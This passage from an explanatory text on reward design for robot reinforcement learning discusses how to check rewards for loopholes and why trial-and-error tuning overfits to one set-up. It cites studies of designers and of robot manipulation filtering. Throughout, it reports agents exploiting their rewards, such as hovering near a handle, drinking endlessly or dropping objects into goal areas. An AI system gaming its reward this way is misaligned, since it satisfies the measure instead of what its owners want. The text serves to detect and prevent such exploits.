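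To check for a loophole, the designer takes a recording of the unwanted behaviour and makes the smallest change that removes it. If the robot reopens the drawer once, for example, the drawer stays shut for those steps in the edited version. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. This check works only once somebody has noticed the behaviour.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that these checks, which people have to do by hand, are impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests generating critical scenarios automatically. The work grows quickly with the number of behaviours, since five make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. For a tidying robot, a program could calculate all the returns from simulated recordings, and people would only have to judge which recordings they preferred.

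### How trial and error fits a reward to one setting

Many designers find their reward by training a robot, watching it, changing the reward's weights and training again. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then observed 30 people, mostly doctoral students, design rewards this way. The participants came from four US universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

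Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

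Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy did not do the task properly in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave the agent 0.3 at every step when it was hungry but not thirsty, because quenching its thirst seemed like progress. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, much as a robot rewarded for being close to a drawer hovers beside it.

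Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people think about rewards. In their study, 83% of participants judged how good each state was in isolation, while only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Calculating the total return, as in the ranking test, corrects this habit.

Participants also fitted their rewards to a particular learning set-up. The researchers retested the rewards of 22 people with three standard algorithms. Fifteen of them had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward scored 138,092 and the final one 1,031. The test is strict because the final reward may have suited the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen.

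Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller comparison of four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These results all come from one simple grid, so the effect could be larger or smaller for robots.

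A designer can guard against this by testing the final reward with a second algorithm, another discount factor and new rooms. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, the policy that closed the fridge in 86.8% of attempts in familiar rooms never succeeded in new ones, because the door opened into a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer tunes a shaping term that is separate from the task reward, or changes the task reward after learning something new about what people want. Changing the task reward only because one algorithm struggles with it can hide the problem.

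### Watch the robot during training

Testing a reward on paper covers only behaviours that somebody has imagined. During training, the designer should therefore measure success separately from the return, using the check from the start of the procedure. If the return rises while the success rate stays flat, the robot may be exploiting the reward, or it may still be learning an early stage of the task.

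Separate logs for each reward term can help to distinguish these cases, although they don't reveal damage that no term measures.

Somebody also has to watch episodes. If the robot exploits the reward in 5% of episodes, watching 20 random ones gives a 64% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, and watching 60 gives a 95% chance. Including the episodes with the highest returns, and those that have a high return but fail the success check, makes the search more efficient. Random episodes are still necessary because a harmful behaviour can pass the check and earn an ordinary return.

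### Filter attempts by behaviour

A program can classify far more attempts than a person can watch. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, the simulator records events such as touching an object, grasping it, dropping it and exceeding a force limit. A program then puts each attempt into one category of success or failure according to which events occurred and in what order. Shukla and colleagues used these categories to choose demonstrations for other robots to imitate. They kept an attempt only if it met the following rules:

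| Sub-task | Required behaviour | Limit on total collision force |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | Grasp the object and return the arm to rest without ever dropping the object | 5,000 newtons |
| Put down | Release the object within 15 cm of its goal, where it must stay | 7,500 newtons |
| Open | Open the drawer by at least 90%, or the fridge by 75%, and leave it open | 10,000 newtons |
| Close | Bring the drawer or fridge within 1% of its range from shut and leave it shut | 10,000 newtons |

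The categories show differences that a success rate doesn't. In one set of tests where robots put objects down, 65.8% of attempts passed the success check at some point. The robot set the object down as the filter requires in only 26.8% of attempts. In another 25.3%, it let go too early and the object dropped into the goal area.

Filtering the demonstrations removed bad examples and partly changed what other robots learned, but it didn't correct the reward that produced those examples. A policy trained on careful placements placed objects about three times as often as it dropped them, while one trained on drops dropped them more than twice as often as it placed them. The careful demonstrations also led to slightly fewer successes in familiar scenes (45.7% compared with 49.2%).

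The force limits are also a weak guarantee of safety. The program adds up the force over the whole attempt, so 200 steps of contact at 50 newtons count the same as a single step at 10,000. When Shukla and colleagues tested the policies for picking up and putting down with a limit of 1,400 newtons, which they based on industry safety standards, success fell by 5% to 20%, depending on the sub-task.

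In *Mobile WAM*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on these filtered demonstrations and counted an attempt as successful only if it still passed the check at the end. The policy closed the drawer in every test, which is a good result for reliability. It doesn't show that the robot closed the drawer gently, because the check doesn't limit the drawer's speed.

### Does every patch create a new loophole?

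One objection to this procedure is that each new term gives the robot something else to exploit. In the worked example, the designer adds a success bonus so that the robot finishes both jobs, but the bonus also makes pushing the furniture twice as fast the better choice. Extra terms make the reward harder to balance, because a reward with three terms has three pairs of weights that can conflict, while a reward with six has 15.

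Using only a simple reward for the outcome can also lead to unwanted behavior. The robot that rammed the furniture into place was rewarded only for finishing, and the agent that kept a door open by exploiting a faulty sensor did reach its apple. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that leaves out an outcome treats it as unimportant. A designer who omits the tipping penalty to keep the formula short in effect gives tipping a weight of zero.

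The kind of terms in a reward matters more than the number of terms. Knox and colleagues distinguish terms for outcomes that people care about from terms that only guide the robot. If the weights are right, a robot that accepts slightly slower progress to avoid tipping the chair is doing what its owner would want. The owner would not want it to give up progress to stay near the handle, because nobody values having a gripper near a handle. An outcome term can therefore stay in the reward permanently, whereas a guidance term should be potential-based or fade out during training.

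The designer can also keep every behaviour that has exposed a fault and recalculate all the returns after each change to the reward, much as programmers rerun old tests when they change their code. The table for the drawer and chair would then gain a sixth row for the robot that finishes at 2 cm per step. This prevents a patch from bringing back an old fault unnoticed, but it can't rule out faults exposed by behaviours that nobody has thought of or seen.
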